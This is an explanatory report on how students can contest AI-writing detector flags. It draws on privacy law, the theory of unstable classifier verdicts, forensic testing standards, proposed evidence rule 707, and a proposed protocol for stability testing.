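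Some states have gone further. Minnesota's consumer data privacy law, in force since July 31, 2025, covers profiling that contributes to important decisions in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and education. A person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. Where feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done to get a different decision. If the data were wrong, she can have the data corrected and the decision reevaluated. The company usually has 45 days to respond, and anyone still dissatisfied can complain to the state attorney general.

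Minnesota students can't yet make much use of this law. It doesn't apply to government bodies such as the University of Minnesota, and many other colleges have until 2029 to comply. It also gives a right to reevaluation only when the underlying data were inaccurate, and an essay that the professor uploaded correctly is accurate data even if the verdict is unreliable.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers if they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline or dismissal. California has adopted broader rules that businesses must comply with by January 1, 2027. People will be able to ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about them, and the rules expressly count suspension and expulsion from education as significant decisions. But the rules apply only to businesses, not to public or nonprofit universities, and only to systems that replace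 or substantially replace human decision-making.

### The rights compared

In the table, "test data" means results that show how a system performs, in general or on the person's own case. Each row assumes that the law applies to the decision, which is often the hardest thing for a student with a flagged essay to establish.

| Law | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Outside review | Test data |
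|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, or equivalent safeguards in national law | Data protection authority or court | No direct right, but an authority or court can obtain information |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | No individual right | Complaint to a market surveillance authority | General accuracy figures, supplied to the organization using the system |
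| UK rules on automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulator or court | No |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a complaint | Certified dispute body or court | Published averages only |
| US constitutional due process, public bodies | Yes | Usually the evidence | Usually some form of hearing | Court | No general right |
| US student records law | Annual notice of rights | Access to records | Hearing on the accuracy of a record | Complaint to the Department of Education | Only if it is in the student's record |
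| US credit laws | Yes | Main reasons | No, but the bureau must investigate disputed data | Regulator or court | No |
| Minnesota privacy law | General privacy notice | Yes | Reevaluation if the data were wrong | Complaint to the attorney general | No |

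## What an unstable verdict proves

Suppose a student obtains the evidence needed for a stability test, which the law seldom entitles her to. She corrects one typo in her flagged essay and reruns the detector, and the flag disappears. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such a flip is not sufficient grounds for reversing the verdict. They are right that it doesn't prove the verdict wrong, but it can greatly weaken the flag as evidence, sometimes enough to change the outcome.

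### What counts as a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about the same person. In their framework the classifier's verdict is the decision, with no panel in between.

- The normatively correct decision fits the facts. If a school's principle is to fail students who cheated, it should fail this student if she cheated and not otherwise.
- The epistemically correct decision is the one that the available information supports. If p(x) is the true probability that a student with features x cheated, and τ is the school's threshold, the school should fail her if p(x) > τ.
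- The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the features in the school's records, either of which may be wrong.

Suppose 100 essays have identical features, 95 of them are AI-written, and the threshold for failing a student is a 90% probability of AI writing. The evidence justifies failing all 100 students, but it is still wrong to fail the five who wrote their own essays. Those five can't complain that the detector misjudged their texts, so they need other evidence, such as drafts.

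These standards take the school's own rules for granted. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because people are likely to settle most disputes over automated decisions by negotiation, not in court. A school that has committed to a principle should accept an argument that follows from it.

### Why one flip does not refute a verdict

Their Theorem 1 covers two nearly identical inputs that receive opposite verdicts. If the epistemically correct decision is the same for both, the classifier must be wrong about one of them, but the opposite verdicts don't show which one.

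In the paper's counterexample, each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability that the person belongs in the positive category equals x. The verdict should be positive above a threshold of 0.5 and negative below it, but the model instead gives a positive verdict only between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 correctly gets a negative verdict, but at 0.26 she would wrongly get a positive one. The flip exposes a real error, but the error is in the verdict at 0.26 rather than in her own.

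The same model can produce a misleading flip for someone it has flagged. A student at 0.74 is correctly flagged. A small edit that moves her to 0.76 removes the flag, although the true probability has gone up. If she showed a panel this flip as proof that the original flag was wrong, she would be relying on a second verdict that is itself the error.

Freiesleben and colleagues also found that their model, using German credit data, rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. The rejection may still have been correct, and approving the larger loan would then have been the mistake, though the flip looks absurd because a larger loan is usually riskier.

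Theorem 1 also requires that the two inputs deserve the same decision. A lender may rightly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because their legal capacity differs. Correcting a typo can't change who wrote an essay, so if the correction flips a detector's verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong about the author. But if chatbots rarely make typos, removing one might really raise the probability of AI writing from 79% to 81%. With a threshold of 80%, both verdicts would be epistemically correct, and the flip would not reveal a fault in the detector.

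This limits an influential idea from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation tells someone what change to her data would have reversed the decision, and Wachter and colleagues hoped these explanations would help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues are similarly pessimistic about two other popular kinds of explanation. LIME estimates whether each feature raises or lowers the score near a given case, and Anchors finds conditions under which the verdict hardly ever changes. If either kind of explanation conflicts with sound common sense, the conflict shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near the case.

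### When equally good models disagree

Disagreement between equally well-justified models is a better ground for reversal. Suppose a developer could have ended up with any of 100 detectors, all equally well supported, and 70 of them flag a student's essay while 30 do not. If the essay deserves a flag, 30 detectors are wrong. If it doesn't, 70 are wrong. A detector drawn at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Theorem 4 states this in general:

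chance of error ≥ min(share of models that flag, share that do not)

The school must have no good reason to think its detector is better than the others, and its data about the student must be correct. The developer should also draw the alternatives at random from the models the same process could have produced, without looking at the student's essay. Otherwise either side could search for models that help its case. The bound does not apply to the three detectors in the Adelphi dispute, because they were separate commercial products and nobody had shown they were equally good.

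Freiesleben and colleagues compare models trained on the same data, so the bound leaves out the arbitrariness that Singh and Castillo attribute to variation in the training data. A small sample of models also tends to make the bound too low. If all possible detectors split evenly on an essay, the minority's share in a random sample of ten averages only about 38%.

The 30% is the share of detectors that clear the essay, not the student's chance of being innocent. Suppose that for each of 1,000 essays, 70 of the 100 detectors flag it and 30 clear it, and the school picks one detector at random for each essay. The school will flag about 700 essays, but the number of innocent students among them depends on how many of the 1,000 essays are AI-written.

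| AI-written essays | Wrong verdicts | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 340 (34%) | 70 | 10% |
| 300 | 580 (58%) | 490 | 70% |

The error rate is above 30% in both rows, as the theorem requires. But a flagged student has a 10% chance of being innocent in one row and a 70% chance in the other. The bound includes missed AI texts as well as false accusations, and it does not account for the base rate. It also falls to zero when all the models agree, even if they are all wrong.

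The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a chatbot, since the right answer doesn't change between runs. If 3 of 20 runs reverse the verdict, at least 15% of the 20 runs were wrong.

### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

A student has a simpler case if the detector analyzed the wrong data. Suppose her professor uploaded another student's file by mistake, and the detector does not flag her own essay. Under Theorem 5, if the model is epistemically correct and correcting the input changes its verdict, the original verdict was wrong. No real model is always correct, but the school can hardly raise that objection after relying on the same model to accuse her.

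Freiesleben and colleagues want to let people see the data about them and also give them "what-if" access, meaning the model's estimates for a limited number of inputs they choose. Huang and Grote propose something similar, with case workers to help people choose their queries. They accept that queries have to be limited, because otherwise someone could use them to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

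What-if access could also produce misleading evidence of instability. Suppose each small edit has a 5% chance of removing a flag, independently of the others. A student who tries 20 edits then has a 64% chance of finding at least one that removes it. The panel therefore needs to see the results of all 20 edits, just as it needs to see all the results from rival detectors.

Freiesleben and colleagues' remaining ground for reversal is overruling evidence, which is any fact the model didn't use that would change the decision. Their examples for a student accused of cheating include drafts, handwritten notes and a version history. Suppose the text alone supports a 90% probability of AI writing, and the school's threshold is 80%. The student then produces a detailed version history, as 80% of honest students and 10% of AI users could. If that evidence is independent of the text, the odds of AI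 writing fall from 9:1 to 9:8. The probability is now about 53%, which is below the threshold, so the school should clear her.

This argument rests on the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. According to Theorem 6, ideal decisions based on more evidence contain no more normative errors on average than those based on less, but the proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a school with an 80% threshold flags 200 students who each have an 85% chance of having cheated, so 30 of them are innocent. New evidence then raises the probability to 95% for half of them and lowers it to 75% for the rest. The school now clears 100 students, 75 of whom cheated. False accusations fall from 30 to 5, but total errors rise from 30 to 80.

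The school should still use the new evidence. A threshold of 80% makes sense if one false accusation is as bad as four missed cheats. By that measure, the new evidence reduces the total harm from 120 to 95.

In practice, schools have no model that can weigh every kind of evidence a student might bring. A student who offers her drafts as evidence has to persuade someone to give them enough weight, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation.

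### How a flip changes the weight of a flag

A flip may weaken a verdict as evidence even if it can't refute it. A flag is fragile if small edits often remove it and stable if they rarely do. In an example with invented figures, 10% of AI-written texts and 4% of human-written ones get fragile flags, while 70% of AI-written texts and 0.5% of human-written ones get stable flags.

Dividing the rate for AI texts by the rate for human texts gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result points to AI. It is 2.5 for a fragile flag and 140 for a stable one. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 10% of essays are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 9. Among 1,000 essays, the results would be:

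| Result | AI-written | Human-written | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable flag | 70 | 4.5 | 140 | 94% |
| Fragile flag | 10 | 36 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Any flag | 80 | 40.5 | 17.8 | 66% |

A panel that knows only that the detector flagged an essay would put the chance of AI writing at 66%, enough to find misconduct more likely than not. If the panel learns that the flag is fragile, the chance falls to 22%, since 10 of the 46 fragile flags are correct. The verdict may still be right, but the panel should drop the case unless it has other evidence. In Huang and Grote's terms, a high flip rate can meet even an overturn standard if the flag is the school's only evidence.

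This is compatible with Theorem 1, which concerns what a flip proves about one input. The likelihood ratio describes how often flags like this one are right.

Even a fragile flag is evidence of AI writing rather than of innocence. In the example, it raises the chance of AI writing from 10% to 22%. If a teacher had already found invented references and put the chance at 80%, a fragile flag would raise it to 91%.

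None of this helps a real student until somebody measures the ratios for her detector on texts of known origin, preferably ones similar to hers. The results could differ considerably from the invented figures. For example, people who disguise AI writing may push its score down toward the threshold, which would make fragile flags more common among AI texts. If fragile flags occurred for 10% of AI texts and only 0.5% of human texts, the ratio would be 20, and a text with a fragile flag would have a 69% chance of being AI writing.

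Measuring the ratio for stable flags takes many human-written texts. At a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 would contain about one stable flag. If it contained two, the estimated ratio would fall from 140 to 70.

### Stable errors and fragile but correct flags

A stability test can hurt an innocent student. In the example, an average of 4.5 innocent students per 1,000 have stable flags, perhaps because they write formulaic prose. The test raises the apparent chance that they used AI from 66% to 94%. It helps the 36 innocent students whose flags are fragile, but it also helps 10 students who did use AI. A panel should not treat a stable result as independent confirmation of the flag, because the test runs the same detector on almost the same text.

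Similar errors occur in systems that send doubtful cases to human experts. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, call it an "audit risk" when the system fails to send a wrong prediction for review, and an "audit cost" when it sends a correct one unnecessarily. They average the outputs of several equally accurate models and calculate a consistency score for each case:

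consistency = |average output − 0.5| − average change in output under small perturbations

If the average output is 0.90 and small perturbations change the models' outputs by an average of 0.10, the score is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. If the average output is 0.55 and the changes are the same size, the score is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The system sends every case that scores below a chosen cut-off to a person.

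In experiments on language tasks and tables of data, this method left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked with several models than with one, and it sent only moderately more cases for review. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that several models can agree on a wrong answer, so some errors will still look consistent.

They also assume that the human reviewer is always right. Sending fragile essay cases to a teacher is useful mainly if she can also look at drafts or talk to the student, since rereading the text rarely settles who wrote it.

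### Whether a fragile verdict is unfair even when correct

A student can object to a fragile verdict without claiming to be innocent. Suppose Ana and Ben both break the rules by having a chatbot write their essays, and both essays contain the same typo. Ana corrects hers and her essay is flagged by the detector, while Ben leaves his in and is not flagged. The verdict on Ana is right, but she can still object that the school failed her for correcting a typo, since Ben cheated in the same way and passed.

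Huang and Grote accept a similar argument about discrimination. A rejected job applicant who would have got an interview if he were white has grounds to contest the decision, even if race was not the main reason for it, because race should have made no difference. A typo should make no difference to a finding of cheating either, although being judged by one's race is a far more serious wrong.

Equally accurate models that disagree raise the same problem. According to *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), a bank may find it harder to justify refusing a loan if an equally accurate model would have approved it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that Black and colleagues call this a "crisis of justifiability".

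One could reply that Ana did cheat, and a speeding driver still owes the fine even if the police didn't stop another speeding car. Equal treatment doesn't require the school to let Ana off, because it could fail Ben instead.

This reply is convincing if the flag only determined whose essay the school investigated. Police may stop one driver and not another by luck, but they have separate proof that the driver they stopped was speeding. Similarly, if the school found three invented references in Ana's essay, she was unlucky to be investigated, but the school has proof of misconduct. If the flag is the only evidence, the school was right by luck, because it had no way to tell her from an innocent student with the same unstable flag and would have failed that student too.

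Arbitrariness is therefore a strong reason not to punish anyone on an unstable flag alone, but it does little to justify reversing a finding that other evidence supports. Students have a further complaint if arbitrary flags fall mostly on one group. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites several studies in which disagreement between models affected some demographic groups more than others, and examines such disparities under Canadian anti-discrimination law.

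Making a detector more stable would not necessarily make it fairer. At a false positive rate of 1%, 1,000 honest students who each submit 40 essays would receive about 400 false flags. If the errors were independent, about a third of the students would be flagged at least once. If the errors depended entirely on writing style, the same ten students could receive all 400 flags, one for every essay they submit. A stability test would not help those ten, because small edits would not remove their flags.

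## What courts and laboratories require of test results

Police, employers and sports authorities have long relied on measurements that can make someone lose a driving license, a job or a career. Because these measurements vary from one attempt to the next, the rules for breath, drug and doping tests provide for a second measurement and specify what happens if it disagrees with the first.

### Duplicate breath samples

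Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Determining agreement of duplicate breath samples*, two breath samples are valid only if both readings are within 10% of their mean. Readings of 0.080 and 0.100 grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath have a mean of 0.090, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.099. Both readings fall outside that range, so the pair is invalid. The rule guards against one-off faults, such as alcohol left in the mouth from a recent drink, which can raise one reading more than the next.

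Oregon uses the same 10% limit. If the readings disagree, the machine stops the test and displays "Sample Correlation Failure", according to the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Determining Agreement of Breath Samples Within a Testing Sequence*. If they agree, it reports the lower one, truncated to two decimal places. Readings of 0.076 and 0.086 agree, even though they fall on opposite sides of the usual legal limit of 0.08. The official result is 0.07, which resolves the uncertainty in the driver's favor.

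The District of Columbia instead allows a fixed difference of 0.02, under the D.C. Municipal Regulations' *Acceptable Ranges for Evidential Breath Tests*. The percentage rule is stricter near the legal limit, where a small error matters most. It allows the two readings to differ by at most 0.016 at a mean of 0.08, and by at most 0.04 at a mean of 0.20.

If a machine always reads too high, both samples will read too high, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The District therefore also requires a check against a reference standard with a known alcohol content. If the reading is off by more than 0.005, the operator must take the machine out of service. The equivalent for an AI-text detector would be to run it regularly on essays of known authorship.

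### Split specimens and B samples

Workplace drug tests for American truck drivers, pilots and other transport workers use a split specimen. The collector divides the worker's urine between two bottles, and one laboratory tests the first. If the result is positive, the worker can ask for a second laboratory to test the other bottle under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

Under the Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.187*, a positive result is final if the second laboratory confirms the drug. If the second laboratory doesn't detect the drug, the doctor who reviews the results must cancel the test and report the unconfirmed result to a government office. This protects workers against mix-ups, contamination and mistakes at the first laboratory.

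The employer can't rely on the first result if the second bottle is missing. The doctor must cancel the test, and the employer must immediately have a new specimen collected under direct observation, without warning the worker. A university faces a similar problem when a detector company has withdrawn the version that flagged an essay. Under an equivalent rule, the university would drop the flag and could ask the student to write something under supervision. The new writing would not show who wrote the original essay, just as a new urine specimen may not show what was in the old one.

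Athletes have a similar protection under the World Anti-Doping Code. The collector seals each urine sample in an A bottle and a B bottle. If the A sample is positive, the athlete can request analysis of the B sample and attend it or send a representative. If the B sample doesn't confirm the finding, the charge that the sample contained a banned substance fails, and any provisional suspension based on it ends. Officials can still charge the athlete with doping on other evidence. The same laboratory usually analyzes both bottles, so the B sample is better at exposing a mix-up than a flaw in the laboratory's method.

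### Measurement uncertainty

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, also requires laboratories to evaluate measurement uncertainty, which is how far a single result could be from the true value. They must report it when it affects whether a result meets a limit. A laboratory that declares a pass or a fail must also document its decision rule, which explains how it allows for the uncertainty. If repeat tests or other quality checks fall outside limits set in advance, the laboratory must act to avoid reporting incorrect results.

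The doping rules for salbutamol, an asthma drug, show how a decision rule can work. The threshold is 1,000 nanograms per milliliter of urine, but a laboratory reports a violation only above 1,200. The general formula is

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × u

where u is the standard uncertainty, a measure of the typical error. For salbutamol, u can be at most 100, which gives a limit of 1,164.5, rounded up to 1,200. Without the rounding, and if errors follow a bell curve, an athlete exactly at the threshold would have a 5% chance of a result above the limit.

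A school could treat detector scores in the same way. If the threshold is 0.80 and ordinary edits move scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the decision limit is about 0.88, and the school would no longer flag an essay that scores 0.85. This margin covers only the variation caused by edits, so it would not help an honest student whose essay scores 0.99.

### Why a rerun is not a second sample

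A deterministic classifier run twice on the same file repeats the same arithmetic and gives the same answer. The second result is therefore not an independent measurement, and it adds almost no evidence that the first is correct.

If two laboratories each wrongly report a drug in 1 of every 1,000 clean specimens, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 clean specimen in a million. A deterministic detector that wrongly flags 1 in 100 human-written essays will flag the same essays however many times it runs, so its error rate stays at 1 in 100. A rerun is still worth doing because it can reveal that someone uploaded the wrong file or used the wrong settings.

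A second detector from another company is closer to a second laboratory, but its errors may not be independent either. If two detectors each flag 1% of human-written essays and their errors are independent, both will flag the same 0.01% of essays. If both tend to wrongly flag plain, formulaic prose, the overlap might be 0.5%, or 50 times as many.

Drug tests and AI-writing detectors also differ in what they measure. A drug is physically present in a urine specimen, and a laboratory can confirm it with a more specific method than the screening test. An essay has no such trace of its author, since a person and a chatbot can write the same sentence. Drafts or a version history are therefore a better way to check a flag than more analysis of the finished text.

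### What courts ask of scientific evidence

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess the reliability of scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, quote the factors that judges may consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
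- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it.

Judges can weigh these factors as they see fit. Some state courts instead use the older *Frye* test, which requires only that the method be generally accepted in its field.

An AI-text detector would only partly satisfy the Daubert factors. Researchers have tested several products and published their error rates, but those rates depend heavily on the threshold and the kind of text. There is no generally accepted standard for how long a text must be or how a user should record the detector's version.

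Weak evidence also passes the Daubert test more often than the list might suggest. Abebe and colleagues report that critics have faulted judges for admitting unreliable forensic evidence, particularly in criminal cases. Even when judges apply the test correctly, they admit much imperfect evidence, because the rules generally rely on juries to discount it.

A 2016 report on forensic science by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have measured how repeatable, reproducible and accurate it is and shown that those levels suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if someone used it reliably in the case at hand. A well-tested breath-alcohol analyzer has foundational validity, but a particular result may still lack validity as applied because the operator skipped the reference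 check.

For a flagged essay, foundational validity requires testing the detector on many similar texts of known authorship. Validity as applied depends on whether the professor uploaded the right file, whether the text was long enough, and whether the detector was the version researchers had tested. A stability test is mostly relevant to validity as applied. A high flip rate can show that the result was too fragile to rely on in this case. Accuracy studies are still needed even when the flip rate is low.

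### Proposed Rule 707

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool must show that the tool is reliable. The requirements are less clear when no expert testifies. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

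The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted "basic scientific instruments". The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

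Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, summarizes the public comments in his report to the judiciary's main rules committee, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He writes that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought unreliable AI evidence was already reaching courts. *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence rather than discourage it.

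The committee's revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated". It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require reasonable notice to the other side. A draft note to the rule lists factors for judges to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether its output "can be reproduced or audited".

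The note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable, although validation studies with a low error rate could overcome this. It also suggests that the opposing party might discredit a result by showing "prior inconsistencies". For someone disputing a detector's verdict, a record that the same detector had cleared the same essay a week earlier would be a good example.

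The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment, which left any version of the rule more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Experts invited to an October 15 meeting in Boston had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports.

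### Who has to follow these rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in federal courts, and states have their own versions. University panels generally don't have to follow either. In Yang's case at the University of Minnesota, the panel could admit an AI-probability score over his objection without deciding whether the detector met the Daubert standard. A judge who reviews a panel's decision doesn't normally apply that standard to the panel's evidence either. The rules would apply if someone offered a detector score in court as proof of who wrote an essay.

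Platforms that remove posts under their own terms are in much the same position as universities. Each state's breath-test rules bind its police, and the split-specimen rule binds employers, laboratories and reviewing doctors in regulated transport work. The World Anti-Doping Code binds the sports bodies that have signed it and their athletes. ISO/IEC 17025 is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accreditation body requires it, and detector companies generally face no such requirement.

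A student can still cite these rules as examples of reasonable care. If a truck driver can have a second laboratory check a positive drug test, a university should be able to explain why a student facing expulsion gets no comparable check.

### Testing a tool on similar cases

A student who obtains a detector's published error rate still doesn't know whether it applies to an essay like hers. Abebe and colleagues address the same problem for criminal defendants. Their main example is probabilistic genotyping, software that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample from several people implicates the defendant. In one 2016 case, two leading programs produced different conclusions from the same sample.

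Defense lawyers often ask to examine such a program's source code. Abebe and colleagues note that this can reveal programming mistakes but shows little about how often the program is wrong. The code would show even less about a trained detector, whose behavior depends mostly on millions or billions of numbers set during training.

Validation studies measure errors, but the people who run them may have an interest in the result. Abebe and colleagues cite a list of eight studies of TrueAllele, a genotyping program. The chief executive of the company that sells it co-wrote seven of them, and he and two of his employees are thanked in the eighth for their help.

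Even an independent study may use test cases unlike the one in court. A program might be right about 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%, perhaps because they contain DNA from more people. Its overall accuracy would not help a defendant whose sample was in that 1%.

Their solution, robust adversarial testing, lets the defense choose the test cases and the standard the tool has to meet. The definition has four parts:

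- A is the tool, which turns any input into an output.
- Q is a distribution of inputs, meaning a kind of case. In practice, a set of test examples represents it.
- F is the family of distributions that the defense considers relevant.
- check(A, Q) is either Pass or Fail, depending on whether the tool performs acceptably on Q.

The tool passes (F, check)-robust adversarial testing if check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F. A single failure on a hard case fails the whole test, even if the tool does well on easier ones.

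To apply the definition, the defense first assembles the available test data. It then picks features of the defendant's case and collects examples that match them. For a DNA sample of 100 picograms, it could start with all the test samples between 95 and 105 picograms, then narrow them to those with the same number of contributors. Finally, it chooses a performance measure and a passing mark, preferably with guidance from researchers in the field.

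Suppose a detector flags a 600-word essay by a student who writes in her second language and corrected it with a grammar tool. Her side could collect human-written essays of 550 to 650 words and sort them by the other two features. It might require the false positive rate to be at most 2%, with 95% confidence. The results, with invented figures, could be:

| Human-written essays of 550–650 words | Essays | False flags | Highest plausible rate | Result |
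|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 14 | 1.1% | Pass |
| By second-language writers | 500 | 3 | 1.5% | Pass |
| Corrected with a grammar tool | 300 | 9 | 5.2% | Fail |
| By second-language writers and corrected with a grammar tool | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | Fail |

The detector fails the test, although it flagged only 0.7% of all the essays. The third row shows that grammar correction is a real problem for it. In the last row, it flagged none of the essays most like hers, but there were too few to rule out a false-flag rate above 2%. With no false flags, 149 essays would have been enough. Abebe and colleagues deliberately count a lack of data as a failure, since it may mean that nobody has tested the tool properly for cases like this.

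It makes sense to put the burden on the tool when its user wants to punish someone based on its output. But a demanding enough family of test distributions would disqualify any tool. If a reliable detector had a 5% probability of failing each check by chance, and the checks were independent, it would fail a test with ten distributions about 40% of the time. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the number of distributions to be decided case by case.

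The method narrows the group of cases, but its result is still an average over a group, so it remains open to their own criticism of validation studies. A detector could pass a test on essays by second-language writers who use grammar tools and still be wrong about this student. The test also doesn't measure whether correcting a typo would change her verdict, so she might want a stability test as well.

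Abebe and colleagues admit that their framework assumes the tool addresses a well-defined question. If it doesn't, the defense should challenge the question instead of measuring error rates. This is a serious problem for AI-text detectors because a school and a detector company may disagree about whether a grammar-corrected essay counts as human-written. The nine false flags in the table might then not be false by the company's definition.

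They also do not settle what happens when the prosecution objects to the defense's choices. A defense lawyer could pick only inputs on which the tool is known to fail, and a court could exclude the results as irrelevant. A university panel may have no such rule, so the student and the university would need to agree on which essays are relevant and what the passing mark is before anyone ran the detector.

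## How a stability test would work

The closest published model for a stability test is an audit of two hiring tools. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate a job applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. They listed changes that should make no difference, such as saving the résumé in another file format, tried to alter one thing at a time, and set limits for an acceptable result. Crystal failed on file format because, for two of its four personality traits, the correlation between scores from PDF and plain-text résumés was about 0.82, below the minimum of 0.90. Rhea and colleagues treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, so a tool that passed could still be invalid.

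That audit tested products, using résumés from dozens of students. An appeal concerns one verdict on one essay, so the procedure needs some changes. The protocol in the table combines existing practices with new steps, but as a whole it is only a proposal. Somebody should try it on essays of known origin before a panel relies on it.

| Step | What the tester does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
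| 1. Preserve | Saves the exact file, score, threshold, version, settings and time | Ordinary research practice |
| 2. Rerun | Runs the unchanged file again on the same version | Rhea and colleagues |
| 3. Compare | Runs the file on the current version and on comparable tools | Partly Rhea and colleagues, who repeated runs a month later; the rules for choosing tools are new |
| 4. Edit | Makes small edits by rules fixed in advance, which blind readers check | Edits adapted from Shill and Nandi; the blind check is new |
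| 5. Use controls | Repeats the test on similar texts of known human and AI origin | Shill and Nandi; Abebe and colleagues |
| 6. Report | Gives flip rates with intervals, margins and all failures | Standard statistics; the consequences for the appeal are new |

### Preserving and rerunning the original

The school should save the exact file that the detector analyzed, which may differ from the essay the student submitted, for example if the professor pasted in the text and missed a page. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets both sides confirm later that they have the same file, since changing even one character changes the code.

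The displayed score may be too coarse to show how close a text came to the threshold. *SlopBench* (2026) reports that Pangram labeled 18 AI-written texts "100 percent AI-generated" with high confidence, although they ranged from 65 to 544 words. The labels were correct, but they did not show which texts came closest to the threshold. The tester should therefore ask the vendor for the underlying score. *SlopBench* also used one fixed version of Pangram and did not report later results from outside that version. In an appeal, the tester should also report results from other versions, but separately.

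A result can also depend on information outside the file. Rhea and colleagues found that if a document contained an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI stored the connection between the two. They could then submit a PDF that was blank except for the email address and get the same personality profile. To check for a similar effect, a tester could run an extra copy of the essay without the student's name, from an account that has never handled the essay.

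Three reruns are enough for a conventional detector. A chatbot's verdict can vary between runs, so the tester should repeat the original prompt many more times at the original temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0 could hide how easily the original verdict could have gone the other way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly advises researchers not to lower a language model's temperature just to make its results less variable.

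The tester then runs the file through the current version of the classifier and through comparable tools. A tool is comparable if independent tests have measured, on this kind of writing, how many human texts it wrongly flags and how many AI texts it catches. Both sides should agree on the tools beforehand, and the report should include every result.

A vendor might notice the test and change its product. One week into the audit by Rhea and colleagues, Humantic AI's representatives worked out what was happening and offered to collaborate. The researchers decided to stay independent. They had no reason to believe the company changed its models in response, but they couldn't rule it out. A tester could check for this by including some texts that the original version had already scored. If a deterministic detector now gives those texts different scores, something has changed.

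### Choosing harmless edits

The edits should be ones that an honest student, a proofreader or a file converter might make, such as correcting a misspelling, moving a comma, changing line breaks or replacing a word with a synonym. Synonyms should come from a dictionary or a person, because if a chatbot supplies them, part of the edited copy is AI-written and a flag on it could be correct.

A program can't reliably check that an edit is harmless. Shill and Nandi used one to score how closely edited texts matched the originals in meaning, with 1 as the closest possible match.

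| Edit | Word positions changed | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative spellings | 0.7% | 0.994 |
| Misspellings | 1.0% | 0.994 |
| Altered numbers | 1.1% | 0.997 |
| Synonyms | 20.9% | 0.917 |
| Automatic paraphrase | 96.1% | 0.874 |

Altered numbers scored higher than misspellings, although changing 1914 to 1941 can ruin a history essay. Two people should therefore compare each edited copy with the original before anyone runs the copies through the detector. They should not know the copy's score or which side would benefit from a changed verdict, and they should reject any copy whose meaning or quality has changed. The tester can include a few copies with deliberate factual errors to check that the readers are paying attention.

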